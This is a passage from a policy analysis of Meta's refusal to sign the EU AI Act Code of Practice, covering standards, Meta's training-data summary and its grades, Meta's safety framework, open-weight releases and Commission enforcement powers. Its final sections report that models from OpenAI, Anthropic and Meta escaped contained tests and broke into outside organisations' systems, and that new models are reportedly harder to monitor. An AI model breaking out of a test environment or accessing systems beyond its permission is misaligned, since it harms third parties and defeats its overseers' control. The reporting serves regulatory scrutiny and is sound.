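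A company that refuses to sign the Code and hopes to rely on a European standard instead will wait years for one. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that European standards take six years on average and that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to reduce this to four. At the faster rate, a standard begun in 2027 would be ready in about 2031. The Commission would then have to review it and list it in the EU's Official Journal before companies that followed it could claim a presumption of conformity.

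Existing standards can help a little in the meantime. The European Commission says the AI Office may consider whether a company has implemented relevant technical standards, for example on cybersecurity or governance. Norvale could cite EN 18286 as evidence that it is well run, but that standard was written for high-risk systems and would not give Norvale a presumption of conformity under Chapter V. A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, would not do so either. The Commission does not think that standard matches even the Act's requirements on quality management.

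If the standards bodies fail to deliver the standards the Commission has requested, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. These also bring a presumption of conformity, but they would be harder to ignore than the Code. Under Article 41, a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solutions meet the requirements "to a level at least equivalent". If Meta and other critics succeeded in discrediting the Code, they could end up with a stricter benchmark.

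### Who decides what is adequate

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, judges whether a non-signatory's measures are adequate. The Act has no procedure for a company to submit its measures and receive a certificate or a decision by a fixed date. If Norvale sent in its gap analysis and heard nothing for a year, it could not safely treat the silence as approval.

A provider can get something close to a formal answer only after the AI Office has serious concerns about a systemic risk. The Office can then open a structured dialogue with the provider. Under Article 93, the provider may offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission may make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. This would settle the matter for Norvale, but the commitments might be as detailed as those in the Code. If the Commission fined Norvale instead, Norvale could challenge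 the fine before the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Act does not define "adequate", so the AI Office might require measures as strong as the Code's, or only measures that satisfy the Act. The wording favours the second reading, because legislators wrote "at least equivalent" into the article on common specifications but left it out of Articles 53 and 55. In practice the difference may be small where the Act's own duty is vague, since officials are likely to judge measures against the Code there.

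It is also unclear whether a provider can make up for a weak measure with a strong one. A provider might skip outside testing but filter its training data far more thoroughly than its competitors do. If the AI Office looks at the overall risk, that could be enough. If it checks each of the Code's measures separately, as the format of a gap analysis encourages, the provider would fail on testing and get little credit for filtering.

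The standard of evidence is also unsettled. Because the state of the art keeps moving, a test that was adequate in 2025 may not be adequate two years later. Signatories face some of the same uncertainty. The European Commission accepts that outside evaluators may at first use inconsistent methods, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about who should count as qualified and independent. But a signatory can at least point to a commitment in the Code and ask the AI Office what it means, whereas Norvale has to propose both the measure and the test for judging it.

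## What Meta has published since refusing

Muse Spark, which Meta put on the EU market on 8 April 2026, was its first major language model since it refused to sign the Code. The duties for general-purpose models had begun eight months earlier, so Muse Spark had to comply from its first day. But Meta has until August 2027 to bring Llama 3.1 405B into compliance. Meta has since published a training-content summary, a new safety framework and several test reports. Of these, EU law requires Meta to publish only the summary.

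### The training-content summary

Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) uses the Commission's mandatory template. The current version is version 2, which Meta last updated on 8 July 2026. It lists Meta Platforms Ireland Limited as the provider. The Irish subsidiary can probably be the provider even if Meta's American staff built the model, because a provider may have its model developed by others. A provider based in the EU needs no representative there, and Meta gives a link to its support page in the field for one.

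| Field | What the template asks for | What Meta wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | A size band for each kind of data | The top band, over 10 trillion tokens, for text, for images and video together, and for audio |
| Latest data | A date | "Up to June 2026" |
| Languages | A description | Multiple languages, including official EU languages |
| Large public datasets | The name of each and a link | No names |
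| Licensed data | Whether the provider has commercial licences | Yes |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | Yes, with a general description |
| Crawled web pages | Crawler names, behaviour, dates, types of site, top domains | Yes, with a link to a page about Meta's crawlers in place of the names, types of site and domains |
| User data | Whether the provider used it, and from which products | Yes, from conversations with the AI and from services "like Facebook and Instagram" |
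| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | "A collection of generative AI models" |
| Signatory of the Code | Yes or no | No |
| Copyright opt-outs | The measures taken and the protocols honoured | The same link to the crawler page |
| Illegal content | The measures taken to remove it | Cleaning, filtering, summarization and ratings |

Meta answers every yes-or-no question, and some of the answers are informative. For example, it confirms that it trained Muse Spark on what people typed to its AI. Its descriptions are much less informative. Meta uses the same sentence, about data "curated and enriched by external vendor networks and Meta personnel", to describe the text, the images and video, the audio, and the private datasets from third parties.

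In the field for naming large public datasets, Meta wrote about licensed data and public posts from Instagram and Facebook, which belong in other parts of the template. Meta may not have used any public dataset large enough to need naming, but in that case it could have said so.

The missing list of domains is the most serious gap, and Meta's complaint about sensitive information was strongest on this point. Meta says its link leads to information about its crawlers, which is not a list of the sites they visited. Without a list, every publisher in Europe would have to ask Meta whether it had used their site.

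Rightsholders learn just as little about opt-outs. Meta writes elsewhere in the summary that its crawlers are "designed to respect standard web protocols", but it never mentions robots.txt or any other opt-out signal. Meta may well honour such signals, though a publisher can't tell from the summary which ones.

Muse Spark went on sale in April, but its training data runs to June. Meta most likely kept training the model and updated the summary for the next release, since Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* appeared on 9 July, one day after the update. The template requires such updates, but the summary still names only "Muse Spark", so readers can't tell which data trained the April model and which Meta added later.

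### How the summary compares with others

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin grades these summaries using a method its researchers published in a peer-reviewed paper. In its 21 July evaluation, *Muse Spark* (2026), the lab gave Meta 53.61 per cent for transparency (grade C) and 48.64 per cent for usefulness (D+).

The lab marks the document as a whole and then each part of the template. The transparency score combines marks for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score combines marks for accessibility and comprehension. The totals are weighted. Meta's four transparency marks average about 67 per cent, but its transparency total is lower, so clarity (44) and completeness (46) must count for much more than consistency (100) and correctness (78).

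Meta scored highest on user data, with 86 per cent for transparency and 100 per cent for usefulness, and lowest on synthetic data, with 16 and 0 per cent. The part on crawled data scored 56 and 24 per cent. AIAL deducted points because Meta put key information on other web pages, and noted that version 1 of the summary was missing.

Meta received full marks for consistency, which are easy to get by repeating one sentence. No outsider can compare the summary with the data, so a good mark for correctness does not show that Meta's account is true. In its notes, the lab also calls the model "MAI Image 2", which is a Microsoft product. The rest of the notes fit Meta's document, so the name looks like a leftover from another evaluation.

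AIAL keeps a running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December 2026, it had found 80 summaries and graded 64. Muse Spark was 56th in a table that runs roughly from best to worst. The list also names 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which AIAL found none.

| Company | The Code | Transparency | Usefulness | Models with no summary found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Signed | C+ | C+ | 1 |
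| Anthropic | Signed | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| Black Forest Labs | Signed | B | C | 4 |
| Google | Signed | C+ | C | 14 |
| IBM | Signed | None graded | None graded | 4 |
| Microsoft | Signed | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Mistral | Signed | C | C | 2 |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| xAI | Safety and Security chapter only | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Meta | Not signed | C | D+ | 0 |
| Nvidia | Not signed | C+ to B | C+ | 0 |
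| DeepSeek | Not signed | D+ | D+ | 0 |

Meta's grades are near the bottom of this group but no lower than those of most of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI does better than Meta only on transparency. Nvidia, which has not signed, has higher grades than most of the signatories. Smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, which developed Apertus, have the highest grades on the whole list. Microsoft's Phi-4 has the lowest, but Microsoft released it in 2024 and so has until August 2027 to publish a summary.

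Signing therefore has little visible connection with the quality of a summary, which is unsurprising because the Code does not cover the summary. The comparison still counts against the idea that signatories are generally more open than Meta about their training data.

At least 36 of the 46 models for which AIAL found no summary belong to companies that signed the code, and none belongs to Meta or xAI. AIAL graded eight Anthropic summaries, for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models, but found none for six older models numbered 4.1 to 4.6. The oldest of the six, Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025, three days after the duty to publish summaries began. Unless AIAL overlooked a document, Anthropic is about sixteen months late with that one. Mistral has five graded summaries, but AIAL found none for two of its Devstral coding models. xAI has two graded summaries, for Grok 4.5 and a voice model, even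 though it turned down the code's Transparency chapter.

The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. Finding the documents was its hardest task, because companies are inconsistent about where and how they publish them. Some of the 46 models may also be variants that another summary covers. In early December the list had no entry for Muse Wonder or Muse Spark Open, two models that Meta released in October, so the zero in Meta's row doesn't prove that Meta has published every summary it is required to publish.

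### Does Muse Spark carry systemic risk?

The Code's Safety and Security chapter and the underlying Article 55 are relevant to Muse Spark only if it is a model with systemic risk. Meta has not published how much compute it used for the model. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods reach the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with "over an order of magnitude less compute". This efficiency claim doesn't establish that Muse Spark used less compute in total, because a developer can adopt a more efficient method and still use more compute overall.

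A rough estimate is possible, because Meta later published the size of a newer version. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, meaning that they do the work on any one token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as version 1.2. The training-content summary puts each of three kinds of data above 10 trillion tokens, which makes at least 30 trillion. If the April model was the same size and saw each token once, the usual formula gives

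6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about three-quarters of the 10²⁵ threshold. The model would cross the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens. Since 30 trillion is a minimum, and the sum leaves out reinforcement learning and the computing used to generate synthetic data, Muse Spark may well be above the line. The public figures do not settle it.

Muse Wonder is an easier case. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes larger base models than those behind Muse Spark, trained at a gigawatt-scale data centre. Their training very likely used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta would also find it hard to argue that the model is not among the most advanced, since Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, said that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

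### The safety framework beside the Code

Meta announced version 2 of its safety framework in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, published the day it released Muse Spark. In the framework itself, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts from disasters it wants to prevent and writes scenarios of how a model could help cause them. Before adding safeguards, it tests whether its model would "substantially contribute" to any of them. Meta rates a model high if it would do so once released, and critical if it would already do so during development or if Meta cannot reduce its danger in the planned form of release. Meta may release a model with either rating only after validated safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower".

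Some of the tests have numerical thresholds. If a model has at least a 75 per cent chance of solving simple hacking challenges of any one type within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it high and gives it harder tests. For biological weapons, one illustrative criterion is that the model refuses or safely answers at least 80 per cent of a set of dangerous questions, and at least 40 per cent when users try to trick it. A model could therefore meet that criterion even if more than half of the attempted tricks produced unsafe answers. Meta says it may raise the figure where the risk is greater.

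Meta's framework is similar in basic design to the one a signatory writes under the Code, and version 2 moved closer in one respect. The February 2025 version barred Meta from further developing a model rated critical or releasing one rated high. Version 2 allows both with safeguards, and Measure 4.2 of the Code likewise lets a signatory proceed once it has judged the risk acceptable. Meta also lowered the threshold for a high rating. A model previously had to "uniquely enable" a scenario, but now it only has to contribute substantially to one, so more models should receive the rating.

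Meta's framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Code also lists radiological and nuclear risks and harmful manipulation. Meta discusses radiological and nuclear risks but treats them as an emerging subject, arguing that the main obstacle to nuclear weapons is getting the materials.

Meta's framework does not list harmful manipulation as a risk area. The closest it comes is a scenario about large-scale fraud, which it places under cybersecurity. Meta may have left manipulation out because the framework covers only harms that are felt immediately or are impossible to remedy, and people's beliefs usually change slowly. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other processes, and after years of running social networks it may well have suitable ones. It would still need to show them to the AI Office, because the Act's definition of systemic risk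 includes effects on society as a whole. Meta also has reason to take manipulation seriously because it designed its newest model, Muse Wonder, to remember personal context across conversations and plans to offer it to users of its Muse assistant.

Meta involves outside experts "where appropriate" when it writes scenarios and when it tests models. This wording lets Meta decide each time that outsiders are not needed, whereas the Code requires them by default. Meta can defend this difference for now because Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators.

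Meta says it will, "as appropriate", report critical incidents and give "relevant authorities" a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. It names no authority and, unlike the Code, sets no deadline. The wording does not breach the Act's duty to report serious incidents, but it is poor evidence of how Meta would meet that duty.

The allocation of responsibility is more convincing. A director of alignment and risk carries out the assessments, the chief AI officer oversees them, an internal governance team reviews the process, and the board oversees compliance. This resembles the four separate roles in Measure 8.1 of the Code. The weak point is that the chief AI officer, who can approve releases, is also the executive who presents Meta's models as rivals to ChatGPT and Claude.

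Meta promises more than the Code requires in one area, public reporting. It says it will publish a "preparedness report" for every frontier model it releases, open or closed, with the test results and its reasons for releasing the model. The Code requires signatories to publish summaries at most.

Meta has kept to this for the early Muse models. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concluded that the remaining risks in the three areas were acceptable for use in the Meta AI assistant. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covered a mode in which several agents work on a question together, and placed it at the same risk levels as the original. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* applied the framework to a version that outside developers could build on. These are Meta's judgements of its own models, and version 1.1 later broke into an outside service during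 testing.

### How much California's law explains

Meta's framework does not show that the AI Act changed the company's behaviour, because California has a similar law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework, review it every year and explain any material change. Much of version 2 of Meta's framework reads like a response to that law.

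Meta counts a model as frontier AI if its training, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, took at least 10²⁶ operations, or if it is unusually capable in one of the risk areas. The compute threshold is the same as in SB 53 and ten times the figure in the AI Act. Llama 3.1 405B is well over the EU threshold but would fall under Meta's framework only on the basis of its capabilities.

The risks in version 2 also match those in SB 53, which covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without real human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. SB 53 does not list manipulation. It requires developers to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use and to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and version 2 has provisions on both. Companies must also describe how they use third parties for outside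 testing, which is consistent with "where appropriate".

Meta published the first version of its framework on 3 February 2025, months before California passed SB 53, so the law can't be why Meta first created one. Meta linked that version to international safety commitments it had signed in May 2024.

The Code also seems to have influenced Version 2 of Meta's framework. Signatories must reassess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that a framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been materially undermined. Version 2 sets the same triggers in nearly the same words and, like the Code, considers how models will be used over the next twelve months. Meta probably consulted the Code, or another company's version of it, when drafting this passage. The requirement is mild, so borrowing it doesn't contradict Meta's complaint of overreach,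 but it does show that Meta found parts of the Code acceptable.

Version 2 may already be out of date. In October 2026 Meta said it had tested Muse Spark Open under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework".

### Which weights Meta has released

Meta's Llama models were open-weight, but the first Muse Spark was closed. Four months later, Meta partly returned to open releases. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had released a model for developers with an emphasis on open access. This was apparently Muse Glimmer, a distilled model with 30 billion parameters.

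Meta released its next large model, Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September through its programming interface and its coding tool, according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). At that point, Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 12 October, Constantin said 1.3 was still undecided. Meta released version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open on 15 October.

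Meta released Muse Wonder, the most capable of these models, on 12 October without publishing its weights. Nine days later, Kitson (2026) reported in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wanted to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. Much like Google, Meta now publishes the weights of some models and keeps its best one closed, which weakens the argument that open weights set Meta apart from the companies that signed.

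The AI Act's open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as The Next Web explained in September. If Muse Wonder is over the systemic-risk threshold, Meta has the same duties whether or not it releases the weights. Constantin's claim that the decision on weights determines Meta's duties under the Act is therefore mostly wrong for a model like Muse Wonder.

The exemption could matter for a smaller model, but it would free Meta only from the documentation duties, since an Irish provider needs no EU representative anyway.

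Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify in any case. Meta released it under its own licence with "limited commercial terms, which allow many developers to use the model for free". The word "many" suggests that others must pay or ask permission, which would probably disqualify the licence, depending on the exact terms. Muse Glimmer is more likely to stay below the systemic-risk compute threshold, since a model with 30 billion parameters would reach it only if trained on more than 55 trillion tokens. But it too would need a licence that meets the Commission's conditions.

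Publishing weights has a larger practical effect, because Muse Spark Open can run on two desktop computers, where Meta can neither monitor misuse nor withdraw the model. Meta gave it extra safety training for this reason. However, PyTorch simultaneously announced tools for fine-tuning the model and for further reinforcement learning, and users can use such tools to remove safeguards as well as to adapt the model to their work. If Muse Spark Open has systemic risk, Article 55 requires Meta to address that danger, as Measure 5.1 of the Code would.

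Under version 2 of the framework, Meta is supposed to retrain a model on dangerous subjects before an open release to see how capable it could become, and to assume that attackers can do the same. Meta said that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for release and published detailed results in a model card, but the full evaluation report was to follow "soon". The framework also makes a move from closed to open release a reason to update a report promptly. A signatory to the Code would have had to give the AI Office its report at release or soon after. A late report matters more for an open model, because Meta cannot recall the weights if a reader finds a mistake in the tests.

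### What the public cannot see

Neither the training-content summary nor the safety framework indicates whether Meta has notified the Commission of a model with systemic risk. A notification for Muse Spark would answer the question about the model's compute, since notifications have to include a compute estimate. Meta may have sent one for Muse Spark, Muse Wonder, both or neither.

Meta has not published its technical documentation, its information for companies that build on its models, or any gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's, and it has no duty to. The Act also requires Meta to have a copyright policy, but not to publish it. The lack of published documents is therefore not evidence that Meta has broken the law. Most of what signatories send to the AI Office is also private, though outsiders know which commitments those companies have made.

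Meta's test reports could supply much of the evidence for a gap analysis on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta would also have to explain why its framework leaves out manipulation and when it uses outside testers, and add a procedure for reporting incidents to the AI Office. It would have to produce almost all of the copyright material from scratch, because its public documents identify neither the opt-out signals it follows nor the websites it crawled.

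## Does signing bring legal certainty?

Signing makes supervision more predictable, but it brings little legal certainty. A signatory knows which measures the AI Office will check, but the Commission can still investigate it and fine it for breaking the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic, the only companies the Commission has publicly confirmed questioning about the safety incidents of 2026, both signed the whole Code.

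### What a signature gives

The European Commission focuses on whether signatories keep their commitments, and says they earn "increased trust" by being open about their measures. Suppose a signatory has a serious cybersecurity breach and reports it on the fourth day. The Code allows five days, so the AI Office would need a strong reason to call the report late. A company that hasn't signed and reports on the fourth day can cite only the Act's phrase "without undue delay" and hope the AI Office agrees that four days is soon enough.

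This answers part of Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty, including some of the vague duties that Meta listed in October 2025.

The Commission promised leniency to signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment. This protects them less than it seems to, because the Commission could not fine any company before August 2026, whether or not it had signed. The promise has no end date, but the Commission justified it on the grounds that the Code had only just come out, which hardly applies to a company that is still behind on its cybersecurity commitments in late 2026.

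A signature can also affect the size of a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission must take a company's commitments under a code of practice into account when it sets the amount. The rule does not specify how much they should count, or whether they should raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a company that kept its commitments should pay less. A company that broke them might get no credit, or might look worse than one that never made any.

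Article 101 may also help signatories, because it lets the Commission fine a provider only for an intentional or negligent infringement. A company that followed a measure from a code the Commission found adequate has a good defense against a charge of negligence. However, a company that followed the same measure without signing could make almost the same defense. Much of the Code's protection seems to come from following its measures, which Meta can do without signing.

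### What a signature does not give

Signing the Code does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, which comes only from complying with harmonised standards or common specifications. The AI Office can therefore find that a company kept every commitment in the Code but still broke the Act. This is most likely with copyright, because the Code's commitments cover less of it than the Act does.

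Signing also does not protect a company from lawsuits by authors. An author who sues over training data relies on copyright law, and the court has to decide whether the developer needed permission to copy the work. A good copyright policy does not settle that question. In the United States, where authors have sued Meta over Llama, courts apply American law, so the Code would matter at most as evidence of what the company had promised elsewhere.

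The Code may also change, with the first review due by summer 2027. A new version does not bind signatories automatically, and they can withdraw from the current one at any time, which protects them from promising more than they intended. But the Commission has not explained whether a signatory that turns down an update could still use the old version to help show compliance. The AI Office can also issue guidance on concepts in the Code, which could change what a commitment means in practice without anyone signing again.

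Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason for refusing to sign because signatories can withdraw. Meta could have signed in July 2025, waited a year to see how the AI Office interpreted the commitments, and left before the fines began. It would have had to explain its departure, just as it has had to explain its refusal.

### The warning to companies outside the Code

The European Commission warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information and model access because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. The office expects to need more detail from them, including about changes they make to a model after release.

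On that account, extra scrutiny fills gaps in what the AI Office knows. Meta could then avoid much of it by volunteering the information, and a signatory that reported badly could attract just as many questions. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written before enforcement began, argues that if the AI Office visibly treated signatories and non-signatories differently, more companies would have a reason to sign, and Meta would face a clear choice between joining the Code and accepting heavier scrutiny. That would make scrutiny a form of pressure, which the US administration had accused the Commission of applying.

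The two accounts predict that the AI Office will question different companies. If it mainly wants information, it should question whichever companies have told it too little, including signatories. If it wants to reward signing, it should question Meta among the first and signatories among the last.

### The powers in force since 2 August 2026

The Commission has four main enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models.

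| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | The request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access through an API or to source code | The AI Office must consult the AI Board first |
| 93 | Request that a provider comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | An order to reduce systemic risk requires serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
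| 101 | Fine the provider | The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and can reply to preliminary findings first |

In practice, the Commission starts by requesting information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It must warn the company about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

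The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are not enough, or after the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the office, raises an alert about systemic risk. Christoph notes that the office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal tests and safeguards.

According to Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* (2024), the Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54 without evaluating its model. That provision doesn't include Article 55, so the Commission has to evaluate a model before ordering its provider to reduce systemic risk. The Commission could therefore fairly quickly order Meta to add the missing domains to its training-content summary, but an order to make Muse Spark safer against misuse would take longer. It can fine a provider for breaching either kind of duty.

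The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount matters only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Startup Intros (2026) gives Meta's revenue for 2024 as $164.5 billion, which would make the ceiling

0.03 × $164.5 billion ≈ $4.9 billion.

The maximum fine depends on revenue in the year before the fine is imposed. Meta took in about $201 billion in 2025, which raises the maximum for 2026 to about $6 billion.

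The same ceiling applies to a company that gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Christoph puts the limit for those offences at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 sets no lower maximum for them. He notes that the maximum is 6 per cent under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and 4 per cent under its data protection law.

These figures are maximums, and the Commission has to consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted. An incomplete training-content summary is unlikely to cost Meta billions. Apart from the rule about commitments and fines, none of the four powers depends on whether a company has signed.

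The AI Office also has sources of information that companies do not control. When enforcement began, the European Commission opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Meta's employees and customers can use these channels, so Meta does not fully control what the AI Office learns about it, even if it stays outside the Code.

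The AI Office's staffing limits what it can do with all this. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reported that the office had 145 people in July 2026, including 34 in the team for regulation and compliance and 38 in the team for AI safety. The Commission had proposed another 38 posts, which still needed approval in the EU's 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, told Soares that such a small staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. An office of that size cannot investigate every non-signatory closely.

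### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the Commission's requests to AI developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had written to more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing developers that had not published a training-content summary or had not answered its informal questions on the subject.

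Those criteria don't depend on whether a company signed the Code. Some of the companies had probably signed it, because most of the models for which the AI Accountability Lab could find no summary belong to signatories.

The other set of questions went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model;
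- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Only the Code requires outside evaluators, so the question about them is relevant to Meta's fear that officials will apply the Code to companies that haven't signed it. The Commission may ask about anything it needs to assess compliance, and asking about outside evaluators doesn't oblige a company to hire them. Still, a non-signatory that received this question would have to justify relying on its own staff, which is the burden Meta would expect. It is unknown whether any non-signatory received it.

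Virkkunen also said that some advanced developers received no request because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them over the previous months. This fits the idea that the AI Office sends formal requests when it lacks information, and it means a company could avoid one by talking to officials, whether or not it had signed the code.

A company that answers a first request faces limited risk. Euractiv reported that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for not responding. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) wrote in September that Virkkunen was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply.

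### Whether Meta received one

Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so it is not publicly known whether Meta was among them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether the Commission had contacted them, but none replied immediately.

If Meta received the copyright questions, a missing summary was probably not the reason, since it had published one for Muse Spark by then. It might have received them if it had ignored informal questions. The AI Office could also have asked about gaps in the summary, but Virkkunen did not list incomplete summaries as a criterion.

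Meta had a better chance of receiving the security questions. In October, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Muse Spark plausibly counted as one of those models, though Meta's strongest model, Muse Wonder, came out only after the requests. If the Commission left Meta out, it may have judged Meta's models less advanced, or it may already have been talking to the company.

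### The safety incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into other organisations' computer systems during testing. The incidents gave the AI Office its first difficult cases.

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about the hacks by rogue AI agents before telling the public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The officials expected more information from both companies and had not decided whether to "follow up more formally". OpenAI also filed a serious-incident report, which the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

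Both companies then voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. According to Constantin's summary of a Euronews report, the Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that by 12 October the Commission was publicly pressing both companies for answers about the risks of their models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the main questions: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

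Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

#### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

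The Act does not apply to "research, testing and development" of models that are not yet on the market, but this exemption does not cover testing in the real world. MLex (2026) pointed out that it is unclear how these rules apply when a model escapes a test meant to be contained and affects real systems. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to explain its interpretation as soon as possible. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the incidents as a test of whether the Act covers such models at all.

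A company can argue that it was testing an unreleased model in isolation, which the exemption protects, and that an accident during the test does not make the model a product. The Commission can answer that the test stopped being contained once the model reached other people's computers. It could also base its case on the company's risk assessment rather than the break-in. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument fits the Commission's view that the duties on systemic risk begin with the main training run, long before release, but a court might find that it leaves the exemption covering very little.

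OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code and still don't know whether the Act covers what happened. This is good evidence for Meta's claim that developers face legal uncertainty, but poor evidence that the Code creates it, because the unclear exemption is in the Act and applies to Meta as well.

Signing may make such a case slightly riskier. A signatory has promised to manage risk and report incidents, and the AI Office can compare its conduct with those promises even while the law is in dispute. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act or for failing to comply with the Commission's requests and measures. If the exemption applied, a broken promise alone should not lead to a fine.

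#### Meta's incident

Meta confirmed its own incident on 5 August, three days after the Commission's powers began. In a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026), a spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Meta, had given a Muse Spark model access to the internet. The spokesperson said the model then exploited a weakness in another company's systems.

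Press reports identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released in July (SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026)). According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, Meta had not confirmed this.

Meta blamed its testing partner, Moon (2026) reported in *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service*. That may be a fair account of the mistake, but Article 55 places the duty to evaluate a model on the provider, and hiring a tester does not transfer that duty. The incident also shows that Meta uses outside testers at least sometimes, which would help it answer the Commission's question about them.

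It is not publicly known whether or when Meta reported the incident to the AI Office. The officials who spoke on 31 July mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Meta had not yet disclosed its case. Incident reports are normally confidential, so the absence of a public report does not suggest that Meta failed to file one.

Meta may not have had to report the incident. The duty applies only to models with systemic risk, and it is unclear from published figures whether Muse Spark is one. The incident would also have to meet the Act's definition of a serious incident. If both conditions were met, the research exemption might protect Meta less than it would OpenAI, whose models were unreleased. Muse Spark had been on the EU market since April, and the Commission treats further development by the same provider as part of the same model. Meta could reply that it was testing a new version, but then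 the date of the test would matter, and Meta has not published it.

| Company | The Code | Outside organisations affected, as first disclosed | Told the Commission | Formal request about the incidents | Formal proceeding by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | One | Yes, before telling the public | Yes | None; reportedly in preparation |
| Anthropic | Signed | Three | Yes, before telling the public | Yes | None; reportedly in preparation |
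| Meta | Not signed | One | Not known | Not known | None known |

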